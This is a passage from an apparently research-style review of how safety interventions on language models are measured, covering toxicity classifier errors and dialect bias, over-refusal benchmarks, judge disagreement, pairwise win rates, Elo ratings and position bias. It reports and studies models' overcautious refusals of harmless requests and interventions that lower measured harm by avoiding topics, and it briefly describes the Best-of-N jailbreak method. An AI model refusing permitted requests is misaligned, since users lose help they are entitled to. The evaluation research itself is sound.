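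People rated 300 continuations from each model. Average human ratings fell roughly in step with average Perspective scores, so the classifier had ranked the interventions in about the right order. But after the strongest interventions, most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false positives. The proportion of false positives is bound to rise somewhat as toxic text becomes rarer, but identity terms also contributed to the increase. In the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2 per cent of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

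Perspective scores also showed a gap between dialects that human ratings did not. When Welbl and colleagues prompted the filtered model with tweets in African-American English, 22 per cent of prompts led to at least one continuation scoring above 0.5, against 14 per cent for tweets in what they call White Aligned English. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 to the continuations of African-American English tweets and 0.04 to the others. With 100 continuations per dialect, the margins of error were about as large as the scores, so the ratings don't support the gap in Perspective scores, though they don't rule out a small one.

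Because of these errors, an intervention can lower the measured harm rate by making a model avoid a subject. Suppose 5 per cent of a model's harmless answers mention a minority group, and the classifier wrongly flags 40 per cent of those answers and 1 per cent of the others. Its overall false-positive rate is about 3 per cent. If a fine-tune stops the model from mentioning the group, that rate drops to 1 per cent, and the measured harm rate falls by almost 2 points without any reduction in harm.

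Xu and colleagues found evidence that detoxification makes models worse at predicting harmless text, especially text that mentions minority identities. They applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and measured its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. The activation-steering method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Crowdworkers also compared continuations from the detoxified models with those of the original GPT-2. The detoxified models tended to drift off topic, and did so more after prompts in African-American English. A toxicity score would measure the drop in toxicity but miss this drift, because an irrelevant continuation can still be polite.

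Later audits have found similar errors in newer classifiers. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Perspective and OpenAI's. The services often relied on group names such as "black" to predict hate speech. They too often flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate speech, and they missed hatred expressed in indirect or coded language. In an intervention study, a classifier that misses such language could fail to detect that a model has replaced open slurs with polite insinuation.

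Replacing trained classifiers with general LLMs has not solved the problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general models on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post reclaimed the slur. None of the eight systems reliably agreed with the community's judgment, and all of them did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Whether a system was built for moderation explained little about its performance. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias in reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. These models were on average 4 per cent less accurate at matching human preferences on African-American English than on mainstream white English.

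These audits mostly concern text written by people, whereas intervention studies score a model's answers, and the right label may differ between the two. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity and so should generally not use reclaimed slurs, even if members of a group can use them safely. A classifier that flags every slur would therefore wrongly flag many human writers but might make few mistakes on an assistant's output. Flagging ordinary identity terms is a mistake even in a model's output, and these errors cancel out when two models are compared only if both use the terms equally often in similar contexts.

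### Refusals and lost helpfulness

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect harm rate, so any intervention that makes a model refuse more often will tend to improve the rate, whether or not the model has learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The usual remedy is to also test the model on harmless prompts that look harmful. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, has 250 of these, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The share that a model refuses is its over-refusal rate. XSTest also has 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that answered everything would have a perfect over-refusal rate.

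Such a test requires deciding which prompts are harmless, and that decision is open to the same errors as a harm label. *OR-Bench* (2024), a larger over-refusal test, used LLMs to sort its prompts. A manual check found that the LLMs could mark a prompt as toxic because of a single keyword, as with a question about which methods of stock trading are illegal. To correct this, *OR-Bench* had a model without safeguards answer each doubtful prompt and checked the answer for harm. If even such a model gives only harmless information, the prompt is probably safe to answer.

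Refusal labels also vary with the labeller. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, labelled refusals in public conversation logs with both GPT-5.4-mini and WildGuard, which agreed on 89 per cent of answers. The choice of labeller could easily account for a difference of 2 or 3 points in over-refusal between two interventions. *OR-Bench* counts both direct and indirect refusals, and a labeller that looks only for phrases such as "I can't help" would miss many of the indirect ones.

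Kireyev used the logs to estimate how refusals affect users in practice. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, partly by chance, so the two groups of users can be compared almost as in an experiment. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and log with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect, though one had an apparent gain, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the refused request. Sending another message is a crude sign of satisfaction, but the large drops are hard to explain unless users minded being refused.

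The form of a refusal also matters to users. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive safeguards, found that they reacted worst to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. A classifier that labels both kinds of answer harmless can't distinguish between them, so an intervention that replaced every flat refusal with safe, useful partial help would not change the measured harm rate.

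An LLM judge that compares two answers can in principle take helpfulness into account. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) tested whether LLM judges treat refusals as users do, using 49,938 pairs of answers on which Chatbot Arena users had already voted. A trained classifier with 88 per cent accuracy separated ethical refusals, which cite harm or morality, from technical ones, which cite a limitation such as a lack of current data. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B then judged the same pairs. Users chose an ethical refusal in 8 per cent of the comparisons that included one, GPT-4o in 31 per cent and Llama in 27 per cent.

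Those shares exaggerate the gap because users called many more ties than the judges did. The win rates below are calculated from Pasch's figures and count each tie as half a win.

| Who judged | Ethical refusals: won / tied / lost | Win rate, ethical refusals | Win rate, technical refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8% / 41% / 51% | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% / 19% / 50% | 40.5% | 34% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% / 15% / 58% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

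The gap between users and GPT-4o shrinks from 23 points to 12, and the gap between users and Llama from 19 points to 6. GPT-4o counted ethical refusals as losses almost exactly as often as users did. The remaining difference is specific to ethical refusals, which both judges preferred to technical refusals, while users preferred technical ones. This pattern persisted when Pasch controlled for answer length. Pasch suggests that the judges' own safety training leads them to reward ethical refusals, but did not test that explanation. The finding probably still matters for newer models, because *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that most of them give ethical justifications.

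Pasch's results don't show that the judges were wrong, because Pasch did not separate harmless requests from harmful ones, and someone who asks for help with a crime will naturally vote against a refusal. Pasch declines to say whether users or judges were closer to the right standard. To find out whether a judge rewards over-refusal, a researcher would have to repeat the comparison on prompts known to be harmless.

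*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined cases in which human annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply or refuse, and found that LLM judges tended to favour compliance. The judges also preferred refusals that suggested a solution or encouraged the user to seek help over bare ones. These findings are consistent with Pasch's data, in which GPT-4o chose compliance more often than refusal but still chose refusal more often than users did. An LLM judge therefore measures some of what a harm rate misses, because it penalises refusals, but it may penalise ethical refusals too lightly to reflect what users want. An over-refusal rate on harmless prompts measures lost helpfulness more directly.

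### Harm rates near zero

When several interventions all bring the measured harm rate close to zero, the rate no longer distinguishes them. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues combined methods and got scores of 0.00 or 0.01 on some tests. They doubted that lowering the scores further would reduce the toxicity people perceive, and warned that it might only worsen the side effects.

Sample size is part of the difficulty. If a model gives no harmful answers to 500 prompts, its true harm rate could be as high as 0.6 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. A researcher who wants an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result needs about 36 prompts per model to separate true harm rates of 30 and 6 per cent, and about 4,700 to separate rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent. Both figures assume independent sets of answers and perfect labels. With the error rates that Gao measured for the HarmBench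 classifier, which flagged 16 per cent of harmless answers, the second figure rises to about 131,000. The false alarms add so much random variation that a half-point difference is hard to detect with fewer prompts.

Researchers can instead use harder prompts, such as jailbreaks, which provoke more harmful answers and make differences between models visible again. But Schwinn and colleagues found that classifiers were least reliable on jailbreaks. False alarms were a particular problem with Best-of-N, a method that tries a request up to 10,000 times with small random changes. Even a classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers has a 63 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 100 independent harmless answers. If a study counts a request as successful after a single flag, its harm rate may be far from zero and still be a poor measure of harm.

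### Disagreement over what counts as harm

Scorers can also disagree because they apply different definitions of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026) compared six prompted LLMs' judgments of whether the same GPT-4o-mini answers were safe. One group of 300 prompts asked for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, and another group of 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. On English answers, alpha was 0.60 for the violence group but −0.04 for the advice group.

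The judges nevertheless gave the same label to the advice answers about 74 per cent of the time. But even two judges that each called 85 per cent of answers safe at random would agree about 75 per cent of the time. When nearly every answer receives the same label, raw agreement is high even if the judges are poor. This happens when harm rates are low, so high agreement is weak support for a scorer unless it is reported with a measure such as alpha.

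At least some of the disagreement arose because the judges applied different rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. Its ratings were fairly consistent when the researchers paraphrased the answers, with an alpha of 0.65. A judge can apply its own rule consistently and still disagree with every other judge, and a majority vote would only hide the question of which rule is right.

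Trained classifiers have the same problem. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also had Llama Guard 4 label the prompts themselves. It marked 36 per cent of the advice prompts as unsafe, while the six LLMs marked between 1 and 29 per cent. It was more lenient than the LLMs on the violence prompts, calling 29 per cent safe, while no LLM called more than about 7 per cent safe. The LLMs could also choose a middle label, "dual-use", which explains some of the difference. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared automated safety judges on 35,508 answers to Chinese prompts and found that their agreement with reference labels varied by prompt type and risk category. Sexual and vulgar content was among the categories with the most conflict.

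In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems for detecting hate speech, including dedicated moderation tools and general LLMs, and concluded that the choice of system determines what is classified as hate speech. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where the research took place, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation tool treated slurs as harmful even in sentences that praised the group, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. Flagging such a sentence is an error if the aim is to detect hatred, but correct under a policy that bans slurs outright.

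Using one classifier for both models keeps the definition of unsafe output constant, but that definition can still decide which intervention wins. Suppose one fine-tune stops a model from giving unlicensed financial advice, and another stops it from insulting people. A classifier trained on abusive comments would show an improvement only from the second fine-tune, while one whose policy covers financial advice but not rudeness would show an improvement only from the first. Reporting each category separately would show why the ranking reversed.

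Writing the intended definition of safety into a judge's prompt does not reliably make the judge apply it. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges, both general LLMs and models built for safety. The judges could use new information in the prompt, but they seldom changed their verdicts when the prompt's definition of safety differed from their usual one. Chance and Chang found a similar pattern for reclaimed slurs. Only systems that take their policy from the prompt could be steered at all, and explicit definitions changed the reasons these systems gave more than their decisions. A researcher who needs a particular definition therefore has to check the judge's labels against human ones on cases where that definition and the judge's usual one lead to different verdicts.

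## What a pairwise win rate measures

A judge that compares two answers doesn't need a threshold for harm, because it only has to pick the better one. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons, over many prompts, in which the judge picks its answer. The same model can have a win rate of 30 or 80 per cent, depending on its opponent, the prompts and the judge's instructions.

### Wins, losses and ties

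If a model wins W comparisons, ties T and loses L, its win rate is:

win rate = (W + T/2) / (W + T + L)

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses this formula, judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) defines the same quantity as the probability that one model beats another on a random prompt, counting a tie as one half. With ties counted this way, two opponents' win rates add up to 100 per cent, and a model that matches its opponent scores 50 per cent.

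Other studies treat ties differently. In the earlier example with 110 wins, 30 ties and 60 losses, the win rate was 62.5 per cent. Dropping the ties gives 110 out of 170, or 64.7 per cent. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) counts a tie as a win for neither side, so one model would score 55 per cent here and the other 30. Under that rule, a model can score below 50 per cent even if it won more often than it lost.

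Dropping ties pushes a win rate away from 50 per cent, and the push is stronger when ties are common. If t is the share of ties:

win rate with half-ties − 50% = (1 − t) × (win rate without ties − 50%)

How ties are counted can reverse a ranking. Suppose a light edit wins 30 comparisons with the original model, ties 60 and loses 10, while a heavy edit wins 60, ties 10 and loses 30. If each tie counts as half a win, the heavy edit leads by 65 per cent to 60. If ties are dropped, the light edit leads by 75 per cent to 67.

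Ties are informative in an intervention study because they often mean that the intervention did not change the answer. If a safety edit changes 10 answers out of 1,000, making eight better and two worse, its win rate is 50.3 per cent if each tie counts as half a win and 80 per cent if ties are excluded. The 80 per cent figure is based on only ten answers and does not show that the other 990 were unchanged.

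The share of ties depends partly on who judges. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, in which users called 30 to 40 per cent of comparisons a draw. LLM judges can declare ties far less often. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), four LLM judges declared ties in only 2 to 7 per cent of pairs built to be equally good. Ties also depend on how researchers handle inconsistent verdicts. *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (2026) shows the judge each pair in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts conflict, whereas *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) discards such pairs.

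A tie on one prompt is weak evidence that two models are equally good overall. Tang and colleagues found that draws were 37 per cent more likely on the easiest prompts and 35 per cent more likely on the most objective ones, but hardly more likely between models with similar ratings. Adding easy prompts to a test would therefore pull a win rate towards 50 per cent even if the models stayed the same. Near-copies can still tie often. In Sood's small sample, a judge gave equal scores on 12 of 14 prompts when the two answers came from a model and its clone, and on 2 of 20 when one came from an unhelpful variant.

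### Opponent, prompts and instructions

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, write the win rate as the average probability that a judge picks the model's answer over an opponent's, taken over random prompts and both sides' answers. A preference function gives this probability for each prompt and pair of answers. The researcher chooses the prompts and the opponent, and the judge supplies the preference function. Changing the prompts, the opponent or the judge changes what the win rate measures, so a win rate reported without them can't be interpreted.

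A win rate depends on the prompts used to measure it. An edit that only affects answers about weapons will tie on almost every cookery question, so its win rate on those questions will stay near 50 per cent however well it works. The same edit might win nearly every comparison on weapons questions.

The judge's instructions vary a great deal between studies. Under the standard Arena-Hard prompt, which Feuer and colleagues reprint, the judge must correct any mistakes, then consider whether the answers are helpful, relevant and concise, and finally look at creativity and missing information. This prompt doesn't mention safety. The prompt in *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* lists two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness, and marks harmlessness as "strictly required", but the judge gives only one verdict. A win could come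 from either criterion, so the win rate doesn't show whether the trained model became safer or more helpful.

When Feuer and colleagues varied the settings of Arena-Hard one at a time, the baseline model and the judge's prompt affected the scores most. Replacing the benchmark's questions with questions from non-technical Reddit forums barely changed the ranking. The choice of questions could still matter for safety, since neither set was meant to provoke harmful answers.

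### Direction without size

A pairwise win rate counts every win equally, whether the better answer is slightly clearer or prevents a death. Sood writes that a comparison alone isn't enough to tell "a narrow win from a blowout". Arena-Hard's judge chooses between "slightly better" and "significantly better", but a plain win rate counts both the same.

Keeping those five grades lets a test distinguish models with fewer prompts. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) estimated how many prompts are needed to distinguish two models of similar quality when each is compared with the same baseline. With average data, a test that used only the direction of each difference needed 1,143 prompts, while one that also used its size needed 930. But five grades still measure harm only coarsely, because an answer can be "significantly better"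 for giving a much fuller recipe or for leaving out instructions for poisoning someone.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much benefit can be lost when comparisons don't record strength of preference. They construct a population in which a small minority benefits greatly from one option while everyone else very slightly prefers the alternatives. With the right group sizes, every option wins exactly half of its comparisons, yet the minority's option produces more benefit on average. If users with the strongest preferences act on them 99 per cent of the time, their formula gives that option about 2.3 times the average benefit of the alternatives. The same arithmetic applies to prompts, so a win rate can be 50 per cent when a few answers would do great harm and many others are trivially better.

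Gölz and colleagues also describe a way around the problem. If one user compared the same pair many times and chose somewhat randomly, they would pick the option they liked less more often when their preference was slight than when it was strong, so the frequency of each choice would show the size of the preference. This is unlikely to help much with harm. A judge that always picks a refusal over bomb-making instructions may also always pick it over a rude remark, and the refusal would then win 100 per cent of the time in both comparisons.

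### Bradley–Terry and Elo ratings

Win rates against different opponents are hard to compare, so many leaderboards convert them into one rating per model. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which gives each model i a strength s_i and assumes that:

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))

A program then finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. *CoArena* (2026), a system for rating AI agents, counts each tie as half a win for each side and calls this the standard approximation. The alternative is to add a parameter for how often ties occur, which is worthwhile when there are enough ties to estimate it.

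Elo ratings, which come from chess, express the same relation on a different scale. Multiplying a Bradley–Terry strength by 400 and dividing by the natural logarithm of 10 gives a rating R, and the formula becomes:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

To convert a win rate p into a rating difference, the formula is turned around:

R_i − R_j = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

A win rate of 62.5 per cent means odds of 1.67 to 1, which is a difference of about 89 Elo points. A difference of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a win rate of 91 per cent.

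Chess federations update Elo ratings after each game. The winner gains points in proportion to how unexpected the win was, and the loser loses the same number, so the order of the games affects the final ratings. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) gives this order dependence as the reason several studies have moved to a Bradley–Terry fit, which weights every comparison equally. A leaderboard can still report the fitted strengths in Elo units.

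Both systems assume that one number per model is enough to predict every pairing. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, A beats B 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats C about 77.8 per cent of the time. In Elo terms, leads of 70 and 147 points add up to about 218. A plain win rate makes no such prediction. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) points out that a win rate against a stated opponent is well defined whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds. When a single intervention is compared with the original model, a rating only expresses the win rate in different units.

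Ratings also have no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every model's rating leaves all predictions unchanged, so no rating corresponds to "safe". *CoArena* lets people mark both results as unacceptable and stores that label separately, but the rating calculation counts it as an ordinary tie.

### Cycles and the choice of baseline

A judge's preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. If it instead prefers C to A, its preferences are non-transitive and form a cycle. No single set of ratings can reproduce a cycle, because A would need a higher rating than B, B a higher one than C, and C a higher one than A.

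Even a careful judge can produce a cycle, preferring answer A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose the judge ranks the answers A, B, C for safety, B, C, A for completeness and C, A, B for clarity, and prefers whichever of two answers ranks higher on more criteria. A then beats B on safety and clarity, B beats C on safety and completeness, and C beats A on completeness and clarity. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that much of the apparent inconsistency in LLMs' choices comes from combining several consistent orderings in this way. A cycle can also arise between whole models. If A, B and C are models and each ordering applies to one of three equally common kinds of prompt, each model beats the next with a win rate of 67 per cent, even if the judge is perfectly consistent on every prompt.

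Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often a judge's preferences form cycles. They took 20 models' answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, showed the judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Within four selected groups of three models, GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 4 to 8 per cent of prompts, most often when all three models were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them on 21 to 23 per cent. Choosing at random would produce cycles on 25 per cent, so by this measure GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely better than chance. Its verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers, which explains some of the cycles, but GPT-4-Turbo produced some even on prompts where order made no difference.

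Both judges date from 2023, but some later judges did no better than GPT-4-Turbo. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, found cycles in 4.7 per cent of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5. Counting cycles tests a judge's reliability without human labels. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) traces this old test to the statisticians Kendall and Smith.

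Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 whole models once both orders were averaged, but they found milder departures from what a single rating per model would predict. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the contestants, had a win rate of 50 per cent against GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 68 per cent against Claude 3 Opus. A single rating per model would therefore predict that GPT-4-Turbo also beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time, but it won 72 per cent, a difference of about 33 Elo points. This is not strong evidence by itself, because chance could easily produce a four-point gap if the three win rates were independent samples of 805 prompts.

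More importantly, Xu and colleagues found that rankings against a single baseline, the method AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use, changed with the choice of baseline. They ranked the models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20 per cent of models held the same rank in every list, and an average of 61 per cent held the same rank in any two lists. Non-transitivity is probably only part of the cause, since sampling error would sometimes make closely matched models swap places even if the judge were perfectly transitive. Whatever the cause, a difference of one or two ranks may depend on the baseline.

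Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the baseline's strength also affects the rankings. They used each of 22 models as the baseline on the 750 prompts of a later version of Arena-Hard and compared each resulting ranking with one based on all possible pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rank correlation was highest (0.96) when the baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model, and lowest (0.82) when it was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts gave no information about how the other models compared with each other. The choice of baseline affected the rankings about as much as the choice of judge.

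A very weak baseline can also hide differences between interventions, and safety studies are prone to this problem. If the original model gives a harmful answer to every test prompt, an edit that produces curt refusals and one that produces safe, useful advice could both win 100 per cent of the time, and only comparing the two directly would show which is better.

Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry strengths to the results. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena only from 0.95 to 0.96, and with 20 models it required roughly ten times as many comparisons as using a shared baseline. Intervention studies seldom have that many models. With an original model and two edited versions, comparing all pairs takes three sets of comparisons instead of two, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against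 relying on a shared baseline when there are three or fewer models.

### When both metrics are right and disagree

A harm rate and a win rate can rank two interventions in opposite orders even when both are measured without error. Suppose researchers test two safety edits on 100 prompts, 10 of which the original model answers harmfully. Edit A improves 80 of the harmless answers and leaves the other 20 answers unchanged, including the 10 harmful ones. Edit B fixes all 10 harmful answers, makes 60 harmless ones slightly worse without making them harmful, and leaves 30 unchanged. A perfect classifier gives A a harm rate of 10% and B a harm rate of 0%, but a perfect judge prefers A's answer to the original on 80 prompts and B's on only 10.

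| | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 10% | 0% |
| "Which is better?": won / tied / lost | 80 / 20 / 0 | 10 / 30 / 60 |
| Win rate for "better" | 90% | 25% |
| "Which is safer?": won / tied / lost | 0 / 100 / 0 | 10 / 90 / 0 |
| Win rate for "safer" | 50% | 55% |

Edit B is clearly better by harm rate and edit A by win rate. Comparing the edits directly would not resolve the conflict, since a consistent judge would prefer A in 85 to 90 per cent of cases. Telling the judge that harmlessness is strictly required would not help either, because edit A and the original are equally harmful on the 10 dangerous prompts, so they still tie, and every answer to the other 90 is already harmless.

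Asking only which answer is safer does reverse the ranking. Edit A now ties everywhere, because it made no answer more or less harmful, and edit B wins on the 10 prompts it repaired. In general, if the judge declares a tie whenever both answers are harmless or both are harmful, the win rate depends only on the two harm rates:

win rate for "safer" = 50% + (original harm rate − new harm rate) / 2

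The disagreement in the example therefore comes from the question put to the judge. Comparing answers in pairs is not enough to cause it.

But this agreement depends on the judge declaring 100 ties for edit A and 90 for edit B. An LLM judge that avoids ties would have to separate harmless answers by some other standard. If it judged them by general quality, the win rates would again be 90 and 25 per cent. If it chose at random, edit A would have a higher win rate than edit B about one time in five. However, Xu and colleagues found that offering a tie option made GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts more dependent on order and increased the number of cycles.

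Judges may also disagree about what "safer" means. The six LLMs that Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared differed on specific aspects of safety, such as whether an answer gave enough warnings. If edit A's 80 improvements all removed needless warnings, a judge that associates warnings with safety would count all 80 as losses, and edit A's win rate for "safer" would be 10 per cent.

### The case for win rates

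Developers often want to know whether people would prefer the new model to the old one. A win rate measures this directly, but a harm rate cannot measure it. In the example, replacing the model with edit B would remove every harmful answer and make more than half of the other answers slightly worse, but the harm rate would show only the first effect.

Zhang and Ranganath prove that when the only evidence about a model is a set of preferences between pairs of answers, only win rates meet two conditions for a good measure. First, for a single prompt with one fixed answer from each side, the score must rise with the probability that the model's answer is preferred. Second, over many prompts and answers, each case must count in proportion to how often it occurs. Win rates here include versions that first stretch or compress the preference probabilities. Harm labels are a different kind of evidence,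 so the proof gives no reason to choose a win rate over a harm rate when labels are available.

Another argument for pairwise comparison is that it does not need a stable scale. Sood reanalysed 480 answers that a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, had scored from 0 to 1. The model gave 61 per cent of them a score of 0.85, and its scores correlated weakly (0.39) with GPT-5's, which served as the reference. But when it scored two answers differently, GPT-5's scores put them in the same order 74 per cent of the time. When both answers were to the same prompt, the order matched for 22 of 26 such pairs.

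Sood concludes that the judge is more useful for comparing answers than for scoring them. The 26 pairs support a weaker claim, because 18 of them included an answer from the unhelpful variant. The judge got all 18 right, but only four of the remaining eight, which compared models closer in quality. The comparisons were also derived from scores given to single answers, so they don't show that a judge does better when it sees both answers together. Sood's argument is also stronger against fine-grained scores than against harm rates, which require only a consistent line between harmful and harmless answers.

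### The case against win rates

Sood accepts that win rates alone are not enough when a decision requires an absolute guarantee or a safety threshold. A rule such as "release the model only if fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers are harmful" can't be stated as a win rate. The usual reply is to compare the model with an opponent whose harm rate is known, but someone still has to measure that rate by labelling the opponent's answers one at a time. With the "safer" instruction and reliable ties, the formula above then gives the new model's harm rate. For example, if the opponent's rate is 10 per cent and the new model's win rate is 55 per cent, the new model's harm rate is zero.

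A more serious objection for safety work is that rare, severe failures have little effect on a win rate. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, tested this by adding long random strings to 5 per cent of the outputs of text-generation models. The damaged models fell to near the bottom of the ranking under two absolute measures, edit distance and word error rate, but the ranking based on pairwise comparisons stayed largely the same. They see some value in this, because pairwise comparisons can identify strong models that occasionally fail badly. This is useful for finding a promising translation system, but it makes win rates a poor way to find a safe assistant.

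Absolute scores can also be insensitive to such failures. In the same experiment, the ranking by chrF, an absolute score based on matching sequences of characters, also hardly changed, probably because a single bad output can lower chrF only so far, whereas a long enough string can raise an edit distance without limit. A harm rate is limited in the same way as chrF, since it counts a mild insult and a workable plan for an attack as one harmful answer each. Its advantage over a win rate is that improvements elsewhere cannot cancel a harmful answer.

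A pairwise win rate can hide rare harmful outputs, which matters most for a widely used model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that when people query models billions of times a day, even very rare harmful outputs will occur. At a billion answers a day, one harmful answer in a million amounts to 1,000 a day. An intervention that introduced those 1,000, slightly improved 2,000 others and left the rest unchanged would have a win rate above 50 per cent.

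Researchers can restore some of the lost sensitivity by choosing prompts that provoke harmful answers. On the 10 dangerous prompts in the worked example, edit B wins 100 per cent of its comparisons and edit A wins 50 per cent, even when the judge is asked which answer is better. But the win rate no longer reflects ordinary use, and the method works only for failures that researchers already know how to provoke.

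## Position, wording and length effects on pairwise verdicts

An LLM judge can change its verdict for reasons unrelated to which answer is better, even when the prompts, opponent and instructions stay the same. The verdict can depend on the order of the two answers (a position effect), on phrasing that doesn't change the content, such as an opening apology (a wording effect), or on how long an answer is (a length effect). To isolate one of these effects, researchers change only that feature and run the judge again. They test position by swapping the answers, and wording or length by adding or rephrasing text without changing what the answer tells the user.

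Interventions often change the wording and length of responses. Fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests usually also makes it apologise more and write less, so its win rate may partly measure how the judge responds to apologies and short answers.

### Swapping the order

When a judge that must name a winner sees a pair in both orders, it picks either the same answer twice or the same position twice. In the second case, the swap has reversed its verdict. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) measured the share of reversals for four judges on 1,200 pairs each. The share ranged from 24 per cent for GPT-OSS-120b, an open OpenAI model, to 53 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1. A judge that may also declare a tie can do so in one order but not the other. If it reverses its verdict on 20 of 100 pairs and declares a tie in only one order on another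 10, its reversal rate is 20 or 30 per cent, depending on whether the researcher counts those ties as reversals.

Some reversals are ordinary inconsistency. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, derived a limit on how many. Suppose the judge favours one answer and picks it with probability p each time, whatever the order. The two verdicts then conflict with probability:

2p(1 − p)

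This is never more than 50 per cent. If the judge instead ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q, the verdicts conflict with probability:

q² + (1 − q)²

A judge that ignores the content of the answers and picks the first one with a fixed probability will reverse at least 50 per cent of its verdicts, on average, when the order is swapped. The four open model families that Awuni and colleagues used as judges reversed 55.4 per cent of their verdicts overall. Gemma 2 reversed 78.8 per cent, the rate expected from a judge that ignored content and picked the first answer 88 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 (47.3 per cent) and Qwen 2.5 (42.1 per cent) were below 50 per cent, so their reversals could come from ordinary inconsistency or from a milder position effect in judges that also respond to content.

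Position bias varies widely among newer judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026, on answers from MT-Bench and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50 per cent. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Moving a model from always first to always second changes its win rate by twice the gap, so with GPT-5.4 as the judge the order alone could shift it by about 17 points. Running the judge again in the same order would not reveal this, because a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 12.5 points, yet both it and Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability above 0.95.

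A judge's position effect on one task poorly predicts its effect on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position gap of only 4.1 points in the test by Norman and colleagues. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model's verdict depended on the order of the summaries for 908 pairs. It chose the second summary in both orders for 794 of those pairs and the first in both orders for only one.

The standard remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and average the verdicts, so that a reversal counts as a tie. (Scoring each answer by itself removes the order altogether, though not necessarily the other effects.) A judge that merely follows position then favours neither model, but its reversals pull the win rate towards 50 per cent. If a share s of the verdicts follows position and the model would win a share w of the rest, then:

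averaged win rate = (1 − s) × w + s/2

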